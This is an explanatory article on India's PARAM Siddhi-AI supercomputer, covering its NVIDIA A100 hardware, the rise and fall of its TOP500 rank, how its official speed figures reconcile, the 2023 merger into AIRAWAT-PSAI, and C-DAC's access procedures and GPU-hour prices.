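# PARAM Siddhi-AI, the first AI supercomputer of India's National Supercomputing Mission

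## What is PARAM Siddhi-AI, and who built it?

PARAM Siddhi-AI is a supercomputer in Pune, in western India. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government research body, brought it into service in 2020 as a shared machine for artificial intelligence research. Its computing power comes from 336 NVIDIA A100 graphics processors. It was the fastest machine in India when it entered the TOP500, the twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers. In 2023 C-DAC joined it to 40 more servers to form a larger system, AIRAWAT-PSAI.

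The Indian government founded C-DAC in 1987, after it had trouble buying supercomputers abroad, and the first PARAM machine followed in 1991. The name means "supreme" in Sanskrit and is also short for "parallel machine". PARAM machines come from different manufacturers. TOP500's *Center for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC)* lists the American company HPE as the manufacturer of PARAM Yuva (2008) and the Indian company Netweb Technologies as the manufacturer of PARAM Yuva II (2013). PARAM Siddhi-AI's measured speed was about twelve times that of PARAM Yuva II.

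The National Supercomputing Mission, which installs supercomputers at Indian universities and laboratories, funded PARAM Siddhi-AI. According to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Status of Deployment of Super Computers* (2025), a written answer to parliament, the government began the Mission in April 2015 with Rs 4,500 crore (45 billion rupees) for seven years, and later extended it to December 2025. That ministry and the Department of Science and Technology run the Mission, and C-DAC and the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru carry it out. India Strategic (2025) reported that a successor programme, NSM 2.0, began in December 2025.

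### The machine part by part

A supercomputer is a group of servers, or nodes, that work on one problem by passing data to each other over a fast network. In an AI supercomputer, most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Speed is usually measured in petaflop/s, where one petaflop/s is a million billion calculations per second. A person doing one calculation per second would need about 32 million years to do what a one-petaflop/s machine does in a second.

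PARAM Siddhi-AI has 42 compute nodes and one login node. Each compute node is an NVIDIA DGX A100, which NVIDIA sells as a complete server. The figures for one node come from the machine's official web page, the National Supercomputing Mission's *PARAM Siddhi-AI*, and the other figures are multiples of these.

| Part | One node | 42 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| A100 GPUs | 8 | 336 |
| GPU memory | 320 GB (40 GB per GPU) | 13.4 TB |
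| AMD EPYC 7742 CPUs | 2 | 84 |
| CPU cores | 128 | 5,376 |
| Main memory | 1 TB | 42 TB |
| Local storage | 14 TB | 588 TB |

That page mixes figures from before and after the 2023 merger. Its text describes the original 42 nodes and 336 GPUs, while the table below the text gives the merged system's 82 nodes and 656 GPUs. The table also lists 20,992 CPU cores for the 82 nodes. That is 256 per node, twice the physical number, because it counts each core's two threads as two cores. TOP500's *PARAM Siddhi-AI* lists 41,664 cores, which is exactly the original machine's 5,376 CPU cores plus 108 processing units on each of its 336 GPUs.

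Suppose a research group trains a language model on all 42 nodes. Shared storage streams the text to the nodes, where the CPUs split it into batches and pass these to the GPUs. Main memory holds the data waiting to be processed. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every GPU keeps a full copy of the model and processes a different batch. From its batch it computes a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's errors. Because the batches differ, the 336 GPUs compute different gradients. They average these over the network and make the same change to every copy of the model before starting the next batch. The software that C-DAC installs on Mission machines includes Horovod, an open-source library for this averaging, according to a presentation by the C-DAC director Sanjay Wandhekar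 (Wandhekar, in *National Supercomputing Mission (NSM)*).

The averaging makes network speed important. A model with one billion parameters produces a 2 GB gradient if each number takes up two bytes. Each node has 1.6 terabits per second of capacity on InfiniBand, a type of network made for supercomputers. That is 25 GB per second for each GPU, enough to transfer the gradient in 0.08 seconds. An ordinary 10-gigabit network would take 1.6 seconds, and the GPUs would spend much of their time waiting.

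GPU memory sets a different limit. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and the running averages used to update it. A 40 GB GPU is therefore full at roughly 2.5 billion parameters, before it stores any intermediate results. A larger model has to be divided among several GPUs, preferably within one node, where the links between them are fastest.

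The shared storage holds 10.5 pebibytes, or about 11.8 million gigabytes, and delivers 250 GB per second. At that rate it could fill the main memory of all 42 nodes in under three minutes. It also keeps checkpoints, saved copies of a partly trained model from which a job can restart after a failure. I-STEM's *PARAM Siddhi-AI*, an entry in the Indian government's catalogue of shared research equipment, identifies the storage as two products from the American company DDN and the main network switch as a CS8500, which has 800 ports. With eight links per node, 42 nodes use 336 ports and 82 nodes use 656, so C-DAC appears to have bought a network with room to double the machine.

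C-DAC connected all this using NVIDIA's SuperPOD, a reference design that specifies how DGX nodes, network and storage fit together. NVIDIA (2020) offered SuperPODs in modules of 20 nodes, up to a total of 140, with InfiniBand between them and flash storage, for which DDN was the first approved supplier. Certified partner companies would install the nodes in racks, cable and configure them, and then help the customer tune its software. NVIDIA said that a conventional supercomputer could take years to plan and install, while a SuperPOD could in many cases take a few weeks. C-DAC ordered 42 nodes, two more than two modules contain, and NVIDIA did not explain the difference. C-DAC's system was the smallest of the four new ones in the announcement. The Korean search company NAVER had taken 140 nodes, a British system was to have 80, and one at Linköping University in Sweden was to have 60.

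### From announcement to ranking in six weeks

NVIDIA made the project public on 5 October 2020, when C-DAC was still "commissioning" the machine, and expected the installation to be complete by the end of the year. According to Voice&Data's *C-DAC to Commission India's Fastest HPC-AI Supercomputer PARAM Siddhi*, a technical advisory committee of the Mission, under V. K. Saraswat of the government think tank Niti Aayog, recommended the machine, and the minister for electronics and the senior civil servants of both sponsoring departments approved it. The same report credits Abhishek Das, a programme director at C-DAC, with the idea and the architecture. NVIDIA's design already settled the make-up of a node and the general layout of the network, so Das probably designed the rest of the architecture: the size of the system, its storage and the software on top.

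The machine ranked in the low sixties on the TOP500 list of 16 November 2020. To qualify, C-DAC had to get the nodes running together and finish the list's speed test beforehand, so the installation was essentially complete within six weeks of the announcement. The public statements give no exact date for the installation.

A day after the list came out, the French computer company Atos (2020) announced that it was the "integration partner" and had put the system into operation with C-DAC's experts. This explains why the TOP500 names the manufacturer as Bull on one page and Eviden on another, both names for Atos's supercomputer business, although the servers are NVIDIA's. I-STEM's entry gives the make as NVIDIA.

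### Procurement and price

No tender or price for PARAM Siddhi-AI is publicly known. Neither appears in the releases from NVIDIA and Atos or in I-STEM's entry, which names the electronics ministry as the funder.

Atos and C-DAC said in a joint statement that Atos became the Mission's technology partner through competitive bidding. Business Standard's *C-DAC, Atos join hands to make supercomputers* describes a three-year contract under which Atos would design, build and install its BullSequana supercomputers in India. PARAM Siddhi-AI is not a BullSequana, but Wandhekar counts it among the systems of the Mission's first two phases, for which Atos was the manufacturer. C-DAC may therefore have bought it under the same contract or a separate one.

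The Mission's other costs don't allow a good estimate of PARAM Siddhi-AI's cost either. In December 2023 the government told parliament that it had spent Rs 1,218 crore on 24 petaflop/s of capacity, according to Rediff's *Govt Spends Rs 1,218 Cr on Supercomputing Mission*. That is about Rs 51 crore per petaflop/s. Three machines that the prime minister inaugurated in September 2024 cost about Rs 130 crore together, according to Machinist, and the ministry puts their combined speed at 4.8 petaflop/s, which works out to about Rs 27 crore per petaflop/s. At those rates, a machine with PARAM Siddhi-AI's theoretical peak of 5.27 petaflop/s would cost roughly Rs 140 crore to Rs 270 crore. That range is weak evidence because most Mission machines consist mainly of CPUs, which cost far more per petaflop/s than GPUs do.

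### How self-reliant was it?

Indian officials presented the machine as a step towards Atmanirbhar Bharat ("self-reliant India"), a national government slogan. In the Department of Science and Technology's *Indias AI supercomputer Param Siddhi 63rd among top 500* (2020), Ashutosh Sharma, then the department's senior civil servant, called it "a compelling piece of our journey in Atmanirbharta".

That description does not fit the hardware. The servers, GPUs and network came from NVIDIA, the CPUs from AMD and the storage from DDN, and a French company helped put them together. Wandhekar describes the Mission's own standard for progress, under which India would learn to make the servers, network, software, processor and liquid cooling, starting with assembly in India, then manufacture, then Indian design. Of these components, C-DAC claimed only the software for PARAM Siddhi-AI.

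That claim covers an "HPC-AI engine" (HPC means high-performance computing), software frameworks and a cloud platform for accessing the machine. The announcements do not explain what the engine does. Atos added that C-DAC's platform incorporated Atos's Codex AI Suite. For the TOP500 test, C-DAC ran the Ubuntu operating system with compilers and mathematical libraries from NVIDIA and Intel. The National Supercomputing Mission's *Open Source Initiatives*, a later description of the Mission's general software, states that C-DAC developed the package "utilizing open-source technologies", on a standard Linux system and with NVIDIA's CUDA drivers for the GPUs. Selecting, combining and maintaining such components is skilled work, and a shared machine is of little use without it, but the country still depends on the same foreign suppliers for the underlying technology.

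The Mission came closer to its aim with the PARAM Rudra series, which includes the three machines of September 2024. C-DAC designed the servers, and two companies, VVDN and Kaynes, make them in India. The Department of Science and Technology's *Indigenous Initiatives for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Specific Supercomputers* (2025), another answer to parliament, reports that about 6,000 were in use by December 2025, but that their processors come from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The PARAM Rudra at the S.N. Bose Centre in Kolkata uses the same GPU as PARAM Siddhi-AI, the A100. C-DAC has also developed its own network, Trinetra, which it had tested at up to 100 gigabits per second by August 2025, according to PIB's *National Supercomputing Mission Powers India's Research Ecosystem with 37 Systems, 40 Petaflops* (2025). PARAM Siddhi-AI's InfiniBand links ran at 200 gigabits per second in 2020, and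 the PARAM Rudra at IIT Bombay still uses InfiniBand.

The processor is the part furthest behind. In slides from about 2021, Wandhekar promised an Indian-designed 96-core chip, AUM, for 2024, to be made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. In December 2025 the government told parliament only that it was contemplating an Indian processor under NSM 2.0. Buying PARAM Siddhi-AI gave researchers a modern machine years before C-DAC could have supplied one of its own design. The Department of Science and Technology nevertheless includes it in the 39 petaflop/s of machines that it describes as "built locally".

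### The Mission's first AI machine

The claim that PARAM Siddhi-AI was the Mission's first dedicated AI supercomputer is better supported, provided that "dedicated" refers to the hardware. Other Mission machines had GPUs, but only in a few nodes alongside many CPU nodes, which suit simulations of weather, fluids and molecules. Three user guides describe other Mission machines for comparison: JNCASR's *PARAM Yukti User Manual*, for a machine in Bengaluru from the same year; IIT Roorkee's *PARAM Ganga Quick Startguide* (2022); and IIT Bombay's *System Architecture and Configuration*, for its PARAM Rudra.

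| Machine | Year | Compute nodes | Nodes with GPUs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM Siddhi-AI | 2020 | 42 | 42 | 100% |
| PARAM Yukti | 2020 | 156 | 10 | 6% |
| PARAM Ganga | 2022 | 312 | 20 | 6% |
| PARAM Rudra, IIT Bombay | 2025 | 602 | 30 | 5% |

An annex to the electronics ministry's answer of February 2025 lists every Mission system and labels PARAM Siddhi-AI the "National AI Facility". Only one other entry has a separate figure for AI performance, a 2024 machine at the National Informatics Centre in Delhi with less than a quarter of PARAM Siddhi-AI's AI rating. However, PARAM Siddhi-AI was always intended for more than AI. C-DAC and its partners always called it an "HPC-AI" system, and Wandhekar says it was meant for both scientific computing and training AI models.

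In the annex, PARAM Siddhi-AI accounts for 6.5 of the combined 35 petaflop/s of the Mission's 34 systems, or nearly a fifth. The next largest, PARAM Pravega in Bengaluru, has 3.3, and the median system has 0.84. PARAM Siddhi-AI kept its lead for more than four years, as none of the 21 machines listed as commissioned from 2021 onwards matched it. According to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026), the Mission had 40 systems and 68 petaflop/s by September 2026. This growth reduced PARAM Siddhi-AI's share to just under a tenth.

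## How fast is it, and what does its TOP500 rank show?

Official sources give five different speeds for PARAM Siddhi-AI. The Department of Science and Technology puts it at 6.5 petaflop/s and 210 "AI petaflops", and the National Supercomputing Mission at 6.745 petaflop/s. TOP500 lists a theoretical peak of 5.27 petaflop/s and a measured speed of 4.62 petaflop/s. All five figures are for the same 336 GPUs, and some also include the machine's 84 CPUs. They differ in arithmetic precision, assumed GPU clock speed, and whether the speed was measured.

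### The Linpack test

Only the 4.62 petaflops figure comes from a test. The TOP500 ranks computers by how fast they run Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of simultaneous equations with random coefficients. Linpack eliminates one unknown at a time until one equation with one unknown remains, then works backwards to find the others. For n equations with n unknowns, this takes about ⅔n³ additions and multiplications. Dividing that number by the running time gives the machine's speed, called Rmax. Rpeak is the theoretical maximum, the speed the machine would reach if every chip calculated all the time and never waited for data.

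The institution that runs the test chooses n, the number of equations. A large n raises the measured speed because doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data only by four, so the chips spend less of their time waiting for data. C-DAC used 1,317,888 equations, which take 1.5 × 10^18 operations to solve, or about five and a half minutes at 4.62 petaflop/s. The coefficients take up 13.9 TB, about 96% of the GPUs' combined memory (each GPU's nominal 40 GB is about 43 billion bytes), so C-DAC had little room for a bigger problem.

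### Why the AI figure is 30 times higher

Linpack uses double precision, in which each number occupies 64 bits and has about 16 significant digits. Long simulations need this precision because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision, so developers usually do most of the training arithmetic with 16-bit numbers.

Shorter numbers take less time to move, and the circuits that multiply them are much smaller. A simple multiplier combines every binary digit of one number with every binary digit of the other. That takes 53 × 53 = 2,809 combinations in double precision and 11 × 11 = 121 in the usual 16-bit format, so a chip of a given size can do many more 16-bit multiplications at once. The A100 does most of them in its Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers together. The speeds below are for one GPU, in teraflop/s (thousandths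 of a petaflop/s), and come from NVIDIA's data sheet.

| Arithmetic | One A100 (teraflop/s) | 336 A100s (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision, without Tensor Cores | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| Double precision, with Tensor Cores | 19.5 | 6.55 |
| 16-bit, with Tensor Cores | 312 | 105 |
| 16-bit, with Tensor Cores and sparsity | 624 | 210 |

The 210 AI petaflops figure comes from the last row. Sparsity here means that two weights in every group of four are zero, so the GPU can skip them. Developers sometimes prune a finished network this way to make it run faster. In ordinary training most weights are not zero, so the realistic ceiling is 105 petaflops.

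### Reconciling the peaks

C-DAC gives a double-precision speed of 6.745 petaflop/s, while the government's lists give 6.5. C-DAC's figure is the sum of 6.55 petaflop/s from the GPUs and 0.19 from the 84 CPUs. Each CPU has 64 cores running at 2.25 GHz, and each core can do 16 double-precision operations per cycle, which makes 2.3 teraflop/s per CPU. The government's figure appears to be the GPUs' share alone, truncated to one decimal place.

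TOP500's Rpeak of 5.27 petaflop/s is lower than either. Subtracting the CPUs' share and dividing the rest by 336 leaves exactly 15.1 teraflop/s for each GPU, or 77% of the figure in the data sheet. NVIDIA calculates its peak rates at the boost clock, the highest speed the chip reaches when power and temperature allow. Whoever prepared the TOP500 entry probably assumed a lower clock speed, but this is an inference from the arithmetic, as neither C-DAC nor TOP500 explains the number.

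Rpeak depends on the speed assumed for each GPU, which differs between other machines built from the same nodes. For AIRAWAT-PSAI, the 82-node system of 2023, TOP500 lists an Rpeak of 13.17 petaflop/s, which matches 656 GPUs at the full 19.5 teraflop/s plus 164 CPUs. NVIDIA's own supercomputer, Selene, ranked fifth in TOP500's *Highlights* (2020) with 63.5 petaflop/s. Its core count implies 560 nodes, and its Rpeak implies 17.1 teraflop/s per GPU.

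| System | Nodes | Rpeak per GPU (teraflop/s) | Rmax as share of listed Rpeak | Share if every GPU counts as 19.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM Siddhi-AI | 42 | 15.1 | 88% | 68% |
| AIRAWAT-PSAI | 82 | 19.5 | 65% | 65% |
| Selene | 560 | 17.1 | 80% | 71% |

Measured on a common basis, the efficiency of C-DAC's system fell only about four percentage points, from 68.5% to 64.5%, when it grew from 42 nodes to 82. The listed figures make the drop look much larger. Part of the loss may come from the test problem used for the larger system, whose 1,597,440 equations fill only about 72% of the GPUs' memory. Selene was more efficient than both configurations with far more nodes, so the number of nodes alone does not explain the drop.

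None of this affects the rank, which depends only on Rmax.

### 62nd or 63rd?

The government announced in November 2020 that PARAM Siddhi-AI had ranked 63rd on the TOP500 list. TOP500's page for the machine now gives its rank on that list as 62nd.

The likely reason is that TOP500 later removed a faster system from the list, which moved everything below it up one place. CIO Insider (2020) reported that Pratyush, a weather forecasting machine in Pune, was 78th, and TOP500 now has it at 77th on the same list. Similar shifts have happened since. In April 2024 TOP500 gave AIRAWAT-PSAI's rank for November 2023 as 90th, and it now gives 89th. PARAM Rudra-104, a newer C-DAC machine in Bengaluru, went from 246th to 245th on the June 2026 list. TOP500 has not said which system it removed in 2020, or why. Both numbers were probably correct when they appeared.

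PARAM Siddhi-AI's speed of 4.62 petaflop/s was 3.5 times the minimum for the TOP500 list that November, and well above the 3.15 petaflop/s needed for the top hundred. It was about 1% of the speed of the top-ranked machine, Japan's Fugaku, which reached 442 petaflop/s.

### The fall to 185th

PARAM Siddhi-AI dropped 27 places in its first six months on the TOP500 list and a total of 123 by June 2024, while its Rmax stayed the same. TOP500 keeps a machine's result from list to list unless its owner submits a new one, so it fell only because faster machines joined the list. The ranks below are the ones TOP500 gives now.

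| List | PARAM Siddhi-AI (4.62 petaflop/s) | AIRAWAT-PSAI (8.50 petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 62 | |
| June 2021 | 89 | |
| November 2021 | 102 | |
| June 2022 | 111 | |
| November 2022 | 120 | |
| June 2023 | 131 | 75 |
| November 2023 | 162 | 89 |
| June 2024 | 185 | 110 |
| November 2024 | | 136 |
| June 2025 | | 162 |
| November 2025 | | 188 |
| June 2026 | | 211 |

### What Linpack leaves out

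The TOP500 rank is a poor guide for someone training a neural network. Linpack does not use 16-bit arithmetic or test how fast the storage can supply text or images. It also measures the whole machine at once, but a group using a single node has the same 2.5 petaflop/s of 16-bit arithmetic whether the system has 42 nodes or 560.

A rough estimate of training time needs the 16-bit ceiling of 105 petaflop/s. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens needs about 5.9 × 10^21 operations. At 40% of the ceiling, which is a good result in practice, all 42 nodes would finish the job in about 39 hours. At the full advertised 210 petaflop/s, it would take under eight hours.

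TOP500 also publishes results for two other tests, which it describes in *HPCG* (2020). HPCG solves equations in which most coefficients are zero, as in many physical simulations, and the chips spend most of their time fetching data from memory. Selene reached 1.62 petaflop/s on it, less than 3% of its Linpack speed. If the same ratio held for PARAM Siddhi-AI, it would reach about 0.12 petaflop/s. The other test, HPL-AI, solves Linpack's kind of problem mostly in low precision and then refines the answer. Fugaku reached 2,000 petaflop/s on HPL-AI, between four and five times its Linpack speed. HPL-AI's arithmetic is closer to that of AI work, but the test uses no training data or neural network. C-DAC's announcements give no result for PARAM Siddhi-AI on either test.

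### The merger of 2023

In 2023, C-DAC added 40 nodes of the same type as the original 42. The electronics ministry paid for the expansion as a "proof of concept" for AIRAWAT, a planned national computing platform for AI. IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal, reported 200 AI petaflops for the expansion and 410 for the combined system. Both figures again assume sparsity; without it, the combined figure is 205.

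The combined system entered the June 2023 TOP500 list in 75th place, with an Rmax of 8.50 petaflop/s. The ranking does not support IndiaAI's claim that this put India "atop the list of AI supercomputing nations worldwide". The TOP500 does not rank AI machines or nations, 74 systems were faster, and Selene had nearly seven times as many nodes of the same type in 2020.

PARAM Siddhi-AI kept its own entry, at 131st, and both systems appeared on three lists in a row. The core counts show that the two entries overlapped. TOP500 includes the GPUs' processing units in its count, which gives each node 992 cores. PARAM Siddhi-AI's 41,664 cores correspond to 42 nodes, and AIRAWAT-PSAI's 81,344 correspond to 82. The 40 new nodes alone would have had 39,680 cores. TOP500 therefore appears to have counted the original nodes twice between June 2023 and June 2024, when the two entries added up to 13.1 petaflop/s,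 although the combined hardware had reached 8.5.

PARAM Siddhi-AI no longer had a separate entry in the TOP500 list of November 2024. *National Supercomputing Mission* (2024), a written answer from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology that month, lists six Indian systems in the ranking. AIRAWAT-PSAI is the highest at 136th, and PARAM Siddhi-AI is absent. PARAM Siddhi-AI was still fast enough to qualify, since the slower Pratyush ranked 270th with 3.76 petaflop/s. C-DAC or TOP500 therefore probably withdrew its entry because it duplicated part of the AIRAWAT-PSAI entry.

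### Where it stands in 2026

Plans to enlarge the system have had little visible effect. In 2023 the ministry had a roadmap to expand AIRAWAT to 1,000 AI petaflops, which would need about 1,600 A100s counted the same way. In September 2024 C-DAC invited bids for eight H100s, the next generation of NVIDIA GPU, to upgrade PARAM Siddhi-AI, according to *India's AI supercomputer to be upgraded with Nvidia chips* (Hiral, 2024), which summarizes a report by the news site Moneycontrol. Eight GPUs fill one server, and even if each were three times as fast as an A100, they would add only about 4% to the combined system's speed. The outcome of the tender is not publicly known. In June 2026 AIRAWAT-PSAI ranked 211th and was still listed with 81,344 cores, A100 GPUs and 8.50 petaflop/s (TOP500, 2026).

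AIRAWAT-PSAI's rank on the November 2026 list can only be estimated, but if it is still listed, it should be near 226th. TOP500's *Arka* shows that Arka, a weather and climate machine in Pune with 8.28 petaflop/s, fell from 219th in June to 234th in November. AIRAWAT-PSAI is slightly faster and ranked eight places higher in June. PARAM Siddhi-AI's original 4.62 petaflop/s would also still be enough for a place on the list, since TOP500 ranks PARAM Rudra-103, another C-DAC machine in Bengaluru, 341st with 4.48 petaflop/s. These older systems remain competitive partly because owners now replace their machines slowly. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), only 27 systems on the November list were new, the lowest turnover in the list's history. The leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, runs at 2,198 petaflop/s, about 260 times AIRAWAT-PSAI's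 speed.

A private company has also overtaken C-DAC within India. TOP500's *Shakti Cloud, Yotta Data Services Private Limited* lists a system of H100s with an Rmax of 84.3 petaflop/s, ten times that of AIRAWAT-PSAI. Shakti Cloud entered the list at 28th in November 2025 and was 35th a year later.

The Department of Science and Technology told parliament in December 2025 that a national facility of 20 petaflop/s was being commissioned. The department called it "India's largest HPC & AI set-up", which can be true only of public machines, because Yotta's system has a theoretical peak of 103 petaflop/s. The facility would have about three times PARAM Siddhi-AI's double-precision peak and one and a half times that of AIRAWAT-PSAI. Part of it may already be running. PARAM Rudra-103 and PARAM Rudra-104 entered the TOP500 in June 2026 with a combined theoretical peak of 17.9 petaflop/s, but C-DAC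 has not publicly identified them as the national facility.

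## How did researchers get time on it, and what did it cost?

Researchers applied to the National PARAM Supercomputing Facility (NPSF), the C-DAC unit in Pune that operates PARAM Siddhi-AI. National Supercomputing Mission projects got computing time free, while everyone else paid by the GPU-hour (one GPU used for one hour). C-DAC set out the rules and prices in *Standard Operating Procedures For NSM HPC Systems*, issued on 13 November 2021, a year after the machine entered the TOP500.

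### How C-DAC planned to divide the time

If all 336 GPUs ran nonstop for a year, they would supply about 2.94 million GPU-hours (336 × 8,760). C-DAC planned to divide this time among four groups.

| Users | Planned share | GPU-hours per year | Same time as GPUs in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM projects | 40% | 1.18 million | 134 |
| Government and academia | 30% | 0.88 million | 101 |
| Start-ups | 20% | 0.59 million | 67 |
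| Industry and others | 10% | 0.29 million | 34 |

The government group includes state-owned companies and projects funded by either of the Mission's two sponsoring departments. C-DAC called the shares estimates and set no rule for enforcing them. The actual supply was also below 2.94 million GPU-hours, because every machine loses time to maintenance and gaps between jobs.

On paper, PARAM Siddhi-AI was more open to outsiders than the Mission's machines at universities, where the same procedures reserve 60% of the time for the host institution's users.

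### From first email to account

Researchers applied by emailing the NPSF help desk. They described the research and its expected results, explained why it needed a supercomputer, and gave the budget, the likely duration and their qualifications. NPSF's Operations Head alone then reviewed the request, checking that the applicant was genuine and judging the merit of the work. This preliminary review was normally supposed to take no more than five working days.

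Under the procedures, applicants were not to treat silence from the Operations Head as a rejection, but the same sentence states that "processing of request will cease". The procedures provide no appeal.

Applicants who passed the review received the form for the Technical Affiliation Scheme (TAS), under which a project becomes an affiliate of NPSF. Each project needed its own form, and applicants could not negotiate the terms. They had to state how many GPUs and how much storage the project needed, which software it used, and whether that software had already run on another machine. They also had to fill in a field for "potential benefits to C-DAC".

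C-DAC expected a project's chief investigator to be a faculty member or research scientist at an Indian institution, or a manager at a company or start-up. Students could work on a project but not lead one. Registration covered up to five accounts, including the chief investigator's.

A member of the support staff checked the completed form and sent it back if anything was missing. The Operations Head then signed it and passed it to the head of C-DAC's HPC department in Pune, who had five working days to decide. A committee chaired by the department head assessed some requests and any calls for proposals, which C-DAC planned to issue about once or twice a year, but the department head could approve or reject any project regardless of the committee's opinion. Support staff gave successful applicants their accounts, and rejected applicants were told why.

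C-DAC aimed to complete the whole process in ten working days, not counting the time applicants took to answer questions. Its schedule gave all ten days to the preliminary review and the final decision, leaving no time for checking the form in between.

Approval lasted at most a year. To continue, the chief investigator had to submit a new form, get a new approval and pay the registration fee again.

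### Logging in and running a job

By 2024 the form was online and applicants could sign it electronically. nasscom, India's technology industry association, published *Access to High Performance AI Computing (HPAIC)* (2024) for start-ups in an AI competition. The guide explains how to get access to the merged AIRAWAT-PSAI system and gives a response time of about seven to ten days.

A user first connected to C-DAC's private network through a VPN, an encrypted link over the internet. The user then logged in to the system's login node with SSH, a standard program for typing commands on a distant computer. Training ran on the compute nodes, which users shared through Slurm, a program that schedules jobs. The user submitted a script with the number of GPUs the job needed and for how long, and Slurm started the job when enough GPUs were free. Under the 2021 procedures, a project could pay extra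 to move its jobs to the front of the queue, but they still had to wait for free GPUs.

Projects could transfer data to the machine over the internet for free, but once a project had moved 5 TB in a month, C-DAC limited its connection to 5 megabits per second until the month ended. At that speed, one more terabyte would take over 18 days.

### What C-DAC charged in 2021

Every project paid a registration fee of Rs 30,000 a year, including the NSM projects that got free GPU time. A project that needed the machine for only a few days still paid for the full year. Storage beyond a default quota cost Rs 350 per terabyte per month, and C-DAC charged for all the space it had reserved for a project, even if the project didn't use it. Each GPU came with 16 CPU cores at no extra cost, which was its equal share of the 128 in a node. The first day of technical advice was also free.

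The price of GPU time depended on the type of user and the length of use. These are the rates in rupees per GPU-hour.

| Users | Under 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM projects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start-ups | 175 | 166 | 158 | 140 | 105 |
| Government and academia | 204 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 122.50 |
| Industry and others | 292 | 277 | 263 | 233 | 175 |

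C-DAC's "base rate" was Rs 175, from which it deducted a subsidy of 30% for government and academia and 40% for start-ups. It did not explain why start-ups paid less than universities. Companies that needed the machine for a few weeks paid a short-term rate of Rs 292, and got the base rate, a 40% discount, only if they took time for twelve months.

The discounts also made a nine-month project poor value. A start-up using the same number of GPUs throughout would have paid the same for twelve months at 40% off as for nine months at 20% off, because each cost as much as 7.2 months at the full rate.

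For example, running one full node of eight GPUs continuously uses 5,760 GPU-hours in 30 days (8 × 24 × 30) and 70,080 in a year. The costs below are in lakh rupees (one lakh is 100,000) and exclude registration and storage.

| User | One node for 30 days | One node for a year |
|---|---|---|
| NSM project | 0 | 0 |
| Start-up | 10.1 | 73.6 |
| University | 11.8 | 85.8 |
| Company | 16.8 | 122.6 |

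Registration and storage added little to bills of this size. With registration and 10 TB of paid storage, the start-up's 30 days would cost about Rs 10.4 lakh. The registration fee mattered more to small projects. A start-up using one GPU for a week would pay Rs 29,400 for the GPU and Rs 30,000 to register.

If the paying groups had used their full shares at the twelve-month rates, C-DAC would have earned about Rs 22 crore a year. Time for NSM projects, valued at the base rate, would have been worth another Rs 21 crore.

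These rates were negotiable. NPSF's manager could reduce them by up to a further 20%, the department head by up to 30%, the executive director in Pune by up to 50%, and C-DAC's director general by more than 50%. Two universities with similar projects could therefore pay very different prices.

### Lower prices after the merger

By October 2024, C-DAC charged start-ups, universities and government bodies the same rate on AIRAWAT-PSAI, Rs 160 per GPU-hour, according to nasscom. The rate fell to Rs 96 for a GPU reserved for a month and Rs 80 for one reserved for a year. At the monthly rate, the example node would cost about Rs 5.5 lakh for 30 days, roughly half of what a start-up or university would have paid in 2021. The storage price had not changed.

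Start-ups in the competition also got 500 free GPU-hours to use within six months. That is enough to run a full node for about two and a half days, or a single GPU for three weeks.

### Does the Mission's Rs 42 rate apply?

The National Supercomputing Mission's *Access to PARAM Systems* gives a much lower price in its general tariff for the Mission's machines. Universities and start-ups pay Rs 42 per GPU-hour for high-priority use, and commercial users pay Rs 100. Universities can also get a limited amount of time free at normal priority.

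This tariff almost certainly does not cover PARAM Siddhi-AI. In 2021, C-DAC set separate charges for PARAM Siddhi-AI and for the machines at host institutions, where a GPU cost 70 paise per minute, or exactly Rs 42 an hour. Three years later, C-DAC charged Rs 160 on the merged system, which confirms that the two tariffs remained separate. The machine's catalogue entry on I-STEM lists six types of user but leaves all their rates blank.

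The Mission has also moved applications for its machines to an online User Creation Portal. Users register with an institutional email address, fill in a form and upload proof of identity, after which they can no longer correct the form. Their head of department or principal investigator and the institution that runs the machine check the documents before the user receives a login. The portal standardizes the paperwork, but C-DAC and the host institutions still allocate time by their own policies. The start-ups that applied for AIRAWAT-PSAI in 2024 used NPSF's own form.

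Host institutions also set their own prices. The Indian Institute of Science charges outside users of PARAM Pravega Rs 42 per GPU-hour if they come from universities, Rs 50 from government laboratories and Rs 150 from industry, plus 18% tax. IIT Gandhinagar's *PARAM ANANTA IITGN Supercomputing Facility* lists rates between Rs 10 and Rs 45 for its machine.

### The astronomers' complaint

Sharma, Vaidya and other Indian astronomers objected in *Computational Astrophysics, Data Science & AI/ML in Astronomy* (2025) that each Mission site selects projects by its own rules, that the host's researchers use most of the computing time, and that there are no regular calls for proposals. A researcher's access therefore depends partly on where they work.

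The astronomers wanted a single national body to allocate time on all the Mission's machines, while keeping a fair share for the hosts. Researchers would submit proposals perhaps four times a year, and committees of specialists from each field would judge them. ACCESS in the United States and PRACE in Europe work similarly. They also argued that without good selection, a machine can be kept busy with work of little scientific value.

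As evidence, Sharma and colleagues noted that papers using XSEDE, the predecessor of ACCESS, received three to seven times as many citations as the average in their fields. This support is weaker than it looks because committees gave XSEDE time to promising projects, often from strong research groups, whose papers might have been cited more than average anyway. It also does not compare central allocation with local allocation. The argument about fairness does not depend on citations, though, and C-DAC's own 60% reservation for host institutions supports it.

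The complaint only partly applies to PARAM Siddhi-AI. It had no host university with a reserved share, and one office handled applications from the whole country. But one department head made the final decision, and the procedures did not require reviewers from the applicant's field.

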